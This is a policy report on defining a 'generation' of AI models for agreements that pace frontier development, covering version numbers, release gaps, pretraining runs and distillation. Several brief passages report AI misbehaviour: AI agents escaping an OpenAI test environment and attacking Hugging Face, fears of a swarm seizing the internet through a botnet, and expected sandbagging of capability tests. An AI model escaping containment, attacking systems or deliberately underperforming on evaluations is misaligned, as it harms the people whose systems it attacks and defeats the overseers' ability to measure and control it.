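# Defining a "generation" of AI models for agreements to pace AI development

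## What a pacing agreement limits, and why it needs a unit

People who follow artificial intelligence often sort models into generations. GPT-4 belongs to one and GPT-5 to the next, along with rival companies' models of similar date and ability. The term is used loosely, which is fine for most purposes, but its meaning began to matter in 2026, when AI companies, their employees and outside researchers proposed ways to slow the development of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A pacing agreement is a voluntary or legal commitment by one or more developers to limit how fast frontier AI capability advances without stopping it. If its terms mention generations, someone has to decide when a new one has begun.

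It is hard to tell from the technology where one generation ends and the next begins, because laboratories build models in overlapping stages, reuse parts of old models and keep changing models after release.

### How laboratories build a frontier model

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the laboratory runs a huge amount of text and computer code through the network, and a program adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. A run can last for months. Along the way, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. They can resume training from a checkpoint, branch off from it or discard it. Pretraining produces the base model, which continues a text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

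The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For pretraining, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four more to work out the correction. A network of 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Laboratories care about this number because more of it has tended to buy more capability. Roose, in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*, traces the industry's commitment to that idea back to 2017, when Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that the best way to better AI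 was more data, more compute and longer training.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and, increasingly, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or proving a theorem, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. One base model can therefore produce many finished models, some far more capable than others. Outsiders know much less about how much this stage improves a model. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the interviewer Patel told Amodei that pretraining had well-known public trends linking compute to results, while reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law. In a statement reproduced in the blogger Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond says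 that the newest capabilities in mathematics and hacking come mostly from longer post-training on older computing clusters, though he gives no figures.

Developers can also move ability from one model to another by distillation, which means training the second model on the first one's outputs. The second model is often much smaller and cheaper to run. Developers can also make a model perform better without any training by improving its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task or test.

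Laboratories use their models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. This use is called internal deployment. An unreleased model can do harm. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that roughly 95 percent of those agents ran on an internal research model and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

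These stages overlap. A laboratory may be pretraining its next base model while one team is still post-training the previous one and another is updating a product already on sale. Older models also generate training data for newer ones and grade their outputs. A year of work at one laboratory would have many branches and no obvious place to divide it into generations.

### Pacing and pausing

The word "pacing" became common in this sense through *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 open letter signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and each country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support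 an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter asks only for the ability to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and that its signatories disagree about the rest. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. The letter also leaves open what would be slowed. Its request concerns automated AI development, the use of AI to build AI, but an earlier sentence refers to "frontier-wide progress", which is much broader.

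Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. He thought this had been speeding up the whole field since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that pacing means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He added that it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

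Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each company gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so they can check training processes as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, the democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He also thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

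*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, defines pacing more exactly, as moderating when developers in a particular jurisdiction build AIs that exceed a set level of capability. This definition has three parts that a lawyer could specify: a level, a date and a territory. It also covers models that are never released to customers, because it applies to development rather than release.

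The two accounts disagree on whether a pause is a kind of pacing. The AI Futures Project lists a temporary pause on improving frontier models as the simplest of four ways to pace, a stopgap until better rules are ready. Amodei distinguishes pausing from pacing, and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. However, his September essay does not fully separate them. It includes a ladder of possible international agreements, and the top rung is a "full pacing, or even 'pause'", according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

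A pause and a pacing agreement can both be written as limits on the rate of progress, so the disagreement matters less than it seems to. A pause sets the limit at zero, while a pacing agreement sets it above zero but below the rate developers would otherwise reach. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the letter, wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that he and most signatories he knows have in mind a slowdown that would still leave progress "much faster than even today's rate". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that progress should be slower than it otherwise could be. Someone could accept both statements and still not know whether a given laboratory was going too fast.

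The simplest kind of pause requires little measurement. The AI Futures Project notes that a government could order companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, and an auditor would then only have to look for training runs. An agreement that allows some progress requires more measurement, because someone has to determine how much progress has taken place.

### A speed limit without a speedometer

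Critics noticed the gap at once. In TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, Eric Hal Schwartz complained that "pacing the frontier" can mean almost anything until somebody gives it a timetable. Nobody had said whether slowing down meant an extra week of safety testing, six months between major generations, or something more dramatic. He was right that a timetable is needed, but "six months between major generations" also needs a definition of "generation", which nobody has given. Amodei's September essay doesn't give one either. He writes of AI's growing ability "to build the next generation of AI" without marking where that generation starts. In December, after Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still opened by asking what it means to pace the frontier.

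Some people doubt that anyone can supply the missing measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". Boaz Barak wants humans to keep control of AI by staying ahead of misaligned systems. Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that this would require capping the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set the cap. A columnist in The New Indian Express compared Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improvement with SALT, the US–Soviet arms talks that capped missile numbers. He observed in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering questions about recipes.

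Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to address part of this problem. This is reasonable because they would work on site, but they would still need to know what to count.

Generations are attractive as a unit because a rate of improvement is continuous and hard to observe, whereas a generation, if someone can define it, either has begun or has not. Hammond's statement relies on the same intuition. He argues that human slowness used to create automatic "buffers" between model releases, in which researchers could probe a new model and everyone else could adapt. He wants governments and companies to create such buffers deliberately between one step-change in capability and the next. But his own example shows that the number of generations depends heavily on the definition. His yardstick is the leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6. He says leaps of this size have been taking three to six months, and he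 expects one at least every 24 hours once AI research is automated. That leap would contain as many as four new generations under a rule that counted every decimal, but none under a rule that counted only whole version numbers.

A pacing agreement can limit the rate of AI development without counting generations. The AI Futures Project's list of things a pacing rule can act on includes shares of compute, estimates of risk and the number of human researchers, but not generations. However, an agreement that uses the phrase "between one generation and the next" needs a generation boundary, the event or measurement that the rule treats as the start of a new generation.

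### Three jobs for a generation in a rule

What the boundary has to be like depends on its use. The simplest use is to space out steps of progress: no new generation may begin within, say, six months of the last. Let T be the minimum time between boundaries and G the largest gain in capability that can occur inside one generation before the rule declares a new one. The average pace over a long period then cannot exceed

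G / T

A rule that spaces out generations limits the pace of progress only if the definition of a generation limits the size of each step. Suppose that capability has a single score, that G is 8 points and that T is half a year. Progress can then average at most 16 points a year. Many informal proposals are weak because they fix T but not G. If a generation can be any size, a laboratory can save up eighteen months of improvements, call them one generation and comply in full. It can also release them as a stream of small updates, none of which counts as a new generation.

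A boundary can also trigger tests. Holland & Knight's lawyers describe how the second step of Amodei's plan might look in a contract. If a model demonstrates a certain capability, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities on its own at a given success rate, it must satisfy set alignment certifications before further development or deployment. The risk of missing a step in capability matters more here than the step's size, because a definition that catches too few models lets a dangerous one go untested, while one that catches too many only makes companies pay for some unnecessary testing. A sensible drafter would therefore set the trigger for tests lower than the boundary for a six-month wait, and would want it to apply while the model is still in training.

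The remaining use of a boundary is to start a waiting period, a set time after training during which a new model may not help develop more capable ones. Anthropic already bars newly trained models that advance the frontier from such work for 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and the AI Futures Project has suggested nine months. For this purpose, a boundary must above all have a date. It must also identify which models have to wait, because a laboratory produces new weights constantly and cannot wait after each set.

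Proposals tend to use "generation" for all these purposes without distinguishing them, but a definition that works for one may be useless for another. For example, a company's product announcement is easy to date, but it comes too late to signal that testing is due, because the model is already finished.

### What a usable definition needs

A laboratory has to be able to apply the definition before it starts a training run. Frontier runs are expensive, and a laboratory that learns only afterwards that it has crossed a boundary has already broken the rule or wasted the money. It knows the planned compute in advance, but can at best forecast the model's capability.

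The definition has to be one that outsiders can check. An embedded evaluator with a company laptop can read training logs, but a foreign government probably cannot, and would have to rely on what it can observe from a distance or what the developer agrees to disclose. The definition also has to work the same way at different laboratories. This is difficult because companies name, train and update their models in their own ways, so a boundary based on one company's habits may fall in the wrong place at another, or may not exist there. For the same reason, a rule must specify whether "the frontier" means the best model at one laboratory or the best across all of them.

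The unit should be hard to game. Any measurable proxy for progress gives developers a reason to improve what the rule does not measure. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect that some companies might make their models deliberately underperform on capability tests, though they think auditors could detect this. The New Indian Express column notes that Amodei concedes limits on inputs may be "gameable".

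Most importantly, the boundary between generations should relate to danger. The AI Futures Project calls the pace of progress an imperfect proxy for what it thinks matters, which is avoiding existential risk, and a count of generations is in turn a proxy for pace. A model may gain ten points in poetry without getting any better at hacking, while another may become able to run a laboratory's experiments unattended even though its average score stays the same.

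These requirements conflict. A limit on training compute is easy to apply in advance and tolerably easy to check, but if Hammond is right about post-training, dangerous capabilities can jump while the amount of training compute barely changes. Measuring those capabilities directly tracks risk far better, but it can't be done from a plan. Which weakness a drafter should accept depends on whether the boundary is meant to space out steps, trigger tests or start a waiting period.

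### Six hard cases

A quick way to test a definition is to apply it to models that do not fit the usual pattern of a new flagship replacing an old one. The rest of the report uses these six examples.

- One set of weights sold under two names. A company changes the label, the price or the safety filter, and the model underneath is identical.
- A model used only internally. It may be the most capable system in existence, like the research model behind most of the Hugging Face agents may have been for OpenAI, and yet have no product name or release date.
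- A long reinforcement-learning run on an old base model. The base is a year old, the abilities are new, and the developer can describe the result as an update.
- A small distilled model that equals an old flagship. It adds nothing to the highest capability reached so far, but it makes that capability cheap enough to run in far larger numbers.
- Unchanged weights in a better harness. No training has taken place, and the system completes tasks that defeated it a month earlier.
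- A model whose training never ends. Its weights change a little every day as it works, so that it has no finished version to test and no last day of training from which to count.

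## Product names and public releases

Under the simplest definition, a generation is whatever the developer numbers as one, and it begins on the day the developer first offers that model to the public. Most people already use the word this way, and anyone can check the release date in the news.

However, "numbers as one" could mean that a new generation requires a new whole number, as when GPT-5 followed GPT-4, or any new number, as when GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1.

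### What the version numbers have meant

Counting whole numbers only, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had this record by the end of November 2026:

| Laboratory | Whole-number releases | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 29, 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude (March 2023), Claude 2 (July 2023), Claude 3 (March 2024), Claude 4 (May 2025), Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 4, 8, 14, 13 |
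| Google | Gemini 1.0 (December 2023), Gemini 2.0 (December 2024), Gemini 3 (November 2025), Gemini 4 (October 2026) | 12, 11, 11 |

A rule requiring six months between whole-number versions would have delayed only one of these releases, Claude 2, in 2023. By Amodei's account, slowing down would have made little sense then. Google releases a new whole-number version about once a year, which seems to reflect a product calendar more than technical progress.

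Most of the releases have had decimal version numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, just over a month after the previous Opus. Fable 5 followed on 9 June, Opus 5 in July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. These six releases spanned 165 days, an average of 33 days apart. In that time, one new generation began if only whole numbers count, and at least five did if decimals also count, since Fable 5 and Opus 5 share a number.

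The decimals also stand for very different kinds of steps. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 two months later, so the later model has the lower number. GPT-4.5 probably took more compute to train than GPT-5. OpenAI's separate line of reasoning models went from o1 straight to o3 because a phone company already uses the name O2. Anthropic released two different models as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and one that October, so a rule based on version numbers would have missed the second.

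Parallel product lines make this worse. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists four tiers of Claude (Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), and Anthropic also offers Mythos to selected customers. The tiers' version numbers don't advance together. Fable 5.2 came out seven weeks after Opus 5.5 despite its lower number, and Freedom Bunker describes it and its twin, Mythos 5.2, as Anthropic's most powerful models to date. OpenAI now has tiers too. It released GPT-6 Sol minutes after Opus 5.5 came out and a few weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A drafter would have to choose one tier to count, or count them all and accept that a cheap small model can start a generation.

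Journalists don't follow the numbers closely either. A timeline in CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (2026) includes four model launches: Claude, Claude 3, Claude 4.5 and Mythos. It omits Claude 2, Claude 4 and Fable 5, but includes a decimal version (4.5) and a model with no number (Mythos). In *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* (2026), the Swedish site Dagens PS explained why Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's call to slow down. It reported Anthropic's statement that the call mainly concerned future models able to automate AI research completely. The heading for this passage means "the brake applies to the next generation", so in that usage Opus 5.5 belongs to the current generation, whatever its number.

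### One model with two names

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, along with a package called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, according to Forkast (2026). The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is the public version, and Mythos is the restricted one.

Anthropic had introduced this arrangement in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 matches Mythos in general intelligence but passes high-risk questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8. Product names can therefore be misleading, since Fable and Mythos are two names for the same model, and the Fable name also covers answers from Opus 4.8.

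Two generations began on 1 September if every product name counts as a generation, but only one did if generations are counted by version number. One is the better count for a rule that spaces out steps of progress, because the second name added no capability. A rule that triggers tests has to treat the versions separately, because Fable's safeguards are part of what a tester would examine, and the tester would learn little about Mythos from a good result for Fable. The names don't matter much for a waiting period, because Anthropic's researchers can use the weights to build a successor whatever the models are called.

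The definition also depends on what "public" means. Anthropic debuted Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from general release. If "public" means general release, the generation would have begun only with Fable 5 in June, two months late. In the meantime, approved customers were using Mythos, and Freedom Bunker reports that a group on the chat service Discord gained access on the first day. A rule would also have to specify whether an evaluation period counts as release. Mowshowitz wrote in late October, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was still in its evaluation period.

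OpenAI used a single name for nearly the same commercial arrangement as Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release Astra broadly while initially limiting its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. Counting names would therefore give two generations at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

A drafter could avoid counting one model twice when it has two names by counting only weights that were not on sale before. Someone with access to the weights would have to compare them, so the rule would no longer rest on names. Outsiders can't see the weights, so The Next Web could report only that Fable 5 and Mythos have the same architecture, meaning the layout of the network. Two models can have the same architecture but completely different weights.

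### How often laboratories release models

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models, which held 3,545 entries on 13 June 2026. Of these, 1,801 are language models from 2018 or later, an average of about 213 a year, or four a week.

This figure covers every kind of developer, and most of the models were never near the frontier, so it is a poor guide to how often any one laboratory releases models. It also depends on Epoch's judgment about which releases count as separate models. Where a model exists in several sizes or checkpoints, Epoch prefers to list the version that used the most compute, and adds the others only if they are notable in their own right.

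Anthropic describes its model releases as overlapping, which is a problem for anyone who wants clear gaps between generations. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, quoted a draft prospectus for the company's share offering, which Reuters had reviewed. In the draft, Anthropic told investors that staying at the frontier inherently involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models, and that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. The company filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October, as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Saini and Wang (2026), in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, say that the filing confirmed a series of earlier Reuters reports about its contents, though they do not single out the sentence about overlapping models.

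In a prospectus, a company warns investors about risks to its business, so Anthropic had a reason to stress its dependence on new models. Still, the release dates fit the description. If releases overlap, "the time between generations" is undefined until a rule specifies which releases to measure between.

### A minimum gap between frontier releases

The LessWrong forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* contains the most developed proposal for spacing out releases. Each laboratory would accept a minimum time between its own "frontier releases", a term with the suggested definition "the first public deployment of a model that exceeds agreed capability or compute thresholds". Minor updates and patches would not count.

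The minimum gap between releases starts at two weeks and grows by two weeks after each qualifying release, up to a maximum of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Laboratories would spend the extra time on outside testing and publishing summaries of each model's risks. If a competitor broke the agreement, the others could shorten their gaps again. This approach is based on arms control, where rivals accepted gradual limits more readily than an immediate stop.

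Suppose a laboratory makes its first qualifying release on 1 January 2027. The gaps before the next four are two, four, six and eight weeks, so release number k can come no earlier than week k × (k − 1). The post estimates that the frontier currently advances by one release every four to six weeks, so the last column shows a laboratory that would otherwise release a model every five weeks.

| Release | Minimum gap before it | Earliest date allowed | Date for a laboratory on a five-week cycle |
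|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | 1 January | 1 January |
| Second | 2 weeks | 15 January | 5 February |
| Third | 4 weeks | 12 February | 12 March |
| Fourth | 6 weeks | 26 March | 23 April |
| Fifth | 8 weeks | 21 May | 18 June |

Without the agreement, the laboratory's fifth release would come on 21 May, so the rule delays it by four weeks. The first two gaps have no effect. The post can also be read as adding the two weeks to a laboratory's usual gap, because it describes everyone delaying their next release by that much. On that reading, the gaps would be seven, nine, eleven and thirteen weeks, and the fifth release would move to 8 October. An actual agreement would have to specify which reading applies.

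The rule starts slowly to make the agreement easy to join, so it has little effect at first. If it had begun with Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and counted only Anthropic's top releases, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 would both have complied. The required gap between releases first reaches its 12-week ceiling before the seventh release. From then on, a laboratory could make about four qualifying releases a year, or about two if the ceiling were 24 weeks.

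The main advantage of this proposal is that outsiders can observe a release without entering a data centre. The post suggests that independent groups could track releases. This is realistic, since Epoch AI already runs a weekly automated search for new models and says that it should generally list major ones within two weeks.

But a release date shows only when a model came out. Somebody still has to decide whether the model counts, which is why the post's definition needs thresholds. If the threshold is fixed, almost every new model will qualify once the frontier has passed it, including a small distilled model that only equals an old flagship. If the threshold rises, the parties have to agree on how far, which means deciding how big a generation is, the question the release date was supposed to avoid.

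According to Freedom Bunker, Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, between mid-October and 18 November 2026. Google would have fully complied with the proposed gaps if these were variants of one release, but four separate frontier releases would have had to be spread over at least 12 weeks.

### Progress between releases

Like many informal proposals, this one sets the time between releases but doesn't limit how much models can improve in each one. A laboratory that goes from one release every five weeks to one every 12 can put 12 weeks of improvements into each. The public would see about four releases a year instead of ten, but the models could be as capable at the end of the year as they would have been on the faster schedule. Users and governments would have more time to prepare for each release, but each would bring a bigger change.

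A laboratory could also hold back several finished models and release them together on the first permitted day. The post doesn't say whether that would count as one release. Calling a large improvement an update would be even easier, since updates are exempt.

Delaying releases might slow development indirectly, because new models bring in the revenue that pays for training. Amodei has also claimed that holding back the Mythos models probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its lead. But the revenue argument seems weak for a company as rich as Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes from its prospectus that it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, so a few weeks' delay to a product would not stop it from training the next one.

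Some models never reach the public. In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, after what the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) described as a poor showing in safety evaluations. A month later, Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to a 6.2. If OpenAI releases that version, its public releases will skip from 6 to 6.2, and a release-based rule will never have counted 6.1.

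Models that exist only inside a laboratory are the hardest case for this definition. The research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack was not publicly released, so it did not begin a generation under a release-based rule. According to Freedom Bunker, people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said in November that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than anything they had shipped. Anthropic had also put new frontier releases on hold. Measured by public releases, its development had stopped completely, even though a laboratory can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

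A rule could instead start each generation on the day a laboratory first uses a model internally. That would cover unreleased models, but outsiders could no longer see the date for themselves.

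## Training lineage: when changed weights make a new model

An embedded evaluator can see when a laboratory first uses a model and, from training records, how the laboratory made it. A generation can therefore be defined by descent, as every model derived from one pretraining run. It begins on the day that run starts.

Strictly speaking, a pretraining run starts from random weights, while later training starts from existing weights. A laboratory's models therefore form family trees, with an arrow from each parent to every model whose training started from the parent's weights. A base model trained from random weights has no parent, so it is the root of its tree. If every other model has exactly one parent, each model traces back to exactly one root, and grouping the models by root gives generations that don't overlap.

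### The appeal of the pretraining run

A laboratory knows when it is about to cross the boundary, because it has to reserve the chips, prepare the data and settle the design well before a large pretraining run starts. Such a run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 (The Decoder, *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*). An evaluator on site can read the start date in the logs.

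Tracing a model's descent also settles some cases that product names could not. One set of weights sold under two names has one ancestry. A model that is never released still belongs to a generation from its first day of training, and unchanged weights in a better harness stay in the same generation.

The definition is close to how some people already use "generation". Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay to a new "frontier" base model, and NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* called this a pause on the company's "next-generation flagship". European Commission guidelines likewise treat a model's large pretraining run as the start of its lifecycle.

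### The run that Anthropic postponed

That delay is a real limit set at the start of a pretraining run. The October prospectus put it at more than a month and gave its purpose as protecting model weights from theft. On 30 November, Amodei said he had moved the start from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. He said the delay was also meant to improve the model's alignment and that no incident had prompted it.

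The start of pretraining is a sensible point for such a delay because nobody can steal weights that do not exist yet, and bad training data is easier to replace before a run than after it. During the delay, Anthropic was improving its pretraining data and its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also assessing whether major algorithmic advances were safe and easy to monitor before using them in training.

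Smaller pretraining research continued. Laboratories test ideas by pretraining small models from random weights, and under the literal wording each of these would start a new generation, so the definition needs a minimum size. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 in the month the postponed run had been due to start.

A single delay doesn't set a pace either. If Anthropic would otherwise start a major run every 52 weeks, a six-week delay would lengthen one interval to 58 weeks. That would lower the average pace over that interval by about 10 percent, assuming progress depends only on these runs. The reported commitment doesn't specify how long Anthropic must delay the following run.

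Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The author still believes that something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The objection is weaker if an evaluator is embedded in the company, and Anthropic agreed in October to let the non-profit METR assess its models and safety practices. METR could check a start date if it had the training logs, but it would struggle to establish how firm the November plan had been. A minimum interval between two actual starts is easier to check than a delay, because it doesn't require knowing what the company would otherwise have done.

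### What counts as one model

A drafter has to know what counts as a model before tracing how one model descends from another. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected over 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations, and found that many don't clearly separate a model from the system around it. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters, which include the weights, and the architecture needed to run them.

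Under this definition, the system includes the instructions a company writes for a model, the documents the model looks up, and the memory and tools in a harness. But an adapter belongs to the model. It is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original ones frozen, and it can't work alone. A laboratory that trained only an adapter therefore couldn't claim that its model was unchanged. A mixture-of-experts network, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, counts as one model because its parts jointly produce one output.

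Taken literally, the definition is far too fine for counting generations, because training adjusts the weights at every step and every checkpoint would be a different model. Sun and colleagues don't claim to settle how large a modification must be before it creates a new model in law. Their definition still helps a drafter because it identifies what to compare before and after a change.

### Where descent becomes unclear

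In continued pretraining, a laboratory trains an existing base model on more data by much the same method as before. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its V3.1 model in August 2025 by training the V3 base on about 840 billion more tokens, adding roughly 6 percent to the original 14.8 trillion. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, made Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 by training the K2 base on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, nearly as many as the 15.5 trillion in K2's own pretraining. Both models belong to the old generation under the strict definition, but to a new one if any continued pretraining, however small, starts a new generation.

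A laboratory can also enlarge a trained model and keep training it. In 2023, the Korean company Upstage took two copies of a 32-layer network, cut eight layers from each and stacked the rest into a 48-layer network. It then pretrained this network further to make its SOLAR model. SOLAR is a new model under Sun and colleagues' proposed definition, because its architecture changed. If generations are defined by descent, however, it belongs to the old generation, because its training did not restart from random weights. A company could exploit a definition based on descent by growing each base model out of the previous one and never starting a second generation.

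Merging gives a model two parents. In its simplest form, engineers average the weights of two networks with the same architecture:

w = a × w₁ + (1 − a) × w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the parents' weights, and a is a share between zero and one. The method works best on models that share a base model, so the merged model usually has the same root as its parents. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights tends to destroy the abilities of both, because they store similar abilities in differently arranged weights. If someone successfully merged models from different roots, the result would share a generation with each parent, although the parents would not share one with each other. A rule could avoid this contradiction by assigning every merged model to the generation of its newest root.

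Distillation transfers abilities from one model to another without copying weights. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on R1's outputs. The weights of these six models descend from Alibaba's and Meta's pretraining runs, but the models learned their new reasoning skills from R1.

Influence of this kind is hard to establish from outside. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reports a December 2024 claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, kept it internal, and used it to write training data and score answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The following month, Amodei denied that any larger or more expensive model had played a part in training 3.5 Sonnet. Records of where the training data came from might have settled the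 dispute, but inspecting the weights probably would not have.

Distillation is also only one of the ways laboratories gain from following close behind a leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls all of these "drafting", a term from cycling. Laboratories can also adopt efficiency gains that others have already proven, or train on the same reinforcement-learning environments. The article estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. If every such benefit counted as descent, most current models would belong to one family. Negotiators who want an agreement to cover distillation would do better to name it explicitly than to rely on the word "derived".

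### A family tree with two base models

Consider a laboratory with two base models, A and B, and five descendants. Solid arrows show inherited weights, and the dotted arrow shows distillation.

```
Base A ───► A1: ordinary post-training
  │          └───► A2: long reinforcement-learning run
  │                 ┊
  └───────► A3: enlarged, pretrained further, post-trained
                    ┊
                    ┊ (outputs only)
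                    ▼
Base B ───► B1 ───► B2: fine-tuned on answers from A2
```

B1 is base B after ordinary post-training. The number of generations depends on what "derived from" means:

| Meaning of "derived from" | Generations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Inherits weights, however much training follows | A, A1, A2 and A3; B, B1 and B2 | 2 |
| Inherits weights, with no further pretraining in between | A, A1 and A2; A3; B, B1 and B2 | 3 |
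| Inherits weights or learns from outputs | All seven | 1 |

If the rule requires six months between generations, the laboratory has to wait to build A3 only under the narrow reading, which treats further pretraining as a break and so makes A3 a new generation. Under either of the other readings, it can build A3 at any time.

If training on another model's outputs counts as lineage, fine-tuning B2 on A2's answers joins two families that were unrelated before the laboratory made B2, and base B retroactively becomes part of A's generation. A laboratory could therefore use one distillation, which needs little compute, to erase a boundary it had already crossed. The drafter could prevent this by permanently fixing a model's generation when its training begins, but would then have to decide whether B2 belongs to A's generation, B's or both.

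Under all three readings, A2 belongs to the same generation as A1, even though A2 may be the most capable and most dangerous of the seven.

### A long reinforcement-learning run on an old base

DeepSeek's R1 is a well-documented case of this kind, because the company disclosed that the base model was V3, which it had released in December 2024. In an experiment called R1-Zero, its researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The model's single-attempt score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. For R1 itself, the researchers added fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later reported that training R1-Zero and R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours in total, compared with 2.8 million for V3.

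An additional 5 percent of chip time turned the base of V3, a conventional chatbot, into the reasoning model R1 without starting a new generation by descent. DeepSeek kept building on the V3 base all year. In December 2025 it released V3.2, which descends from that base through V3.1 and which DeepSeek described as comparable to GPT-5. V3.2's post-training budget alone exceeded 10 percent of the cost of pretraining. V3.2 is a less clean example than R1 because it also involved further pretraining, but under the strict definition, V3, R1, V3.1 and V3.2 are one generation.

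The leading American companies seldom disclose which of their models share a base, so outsiders can't repeat this exercise for most frontier models. Hammond's leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 may be of the same kind. If those two models share a base, a rule based on pretraining runs would put them in the same generation.

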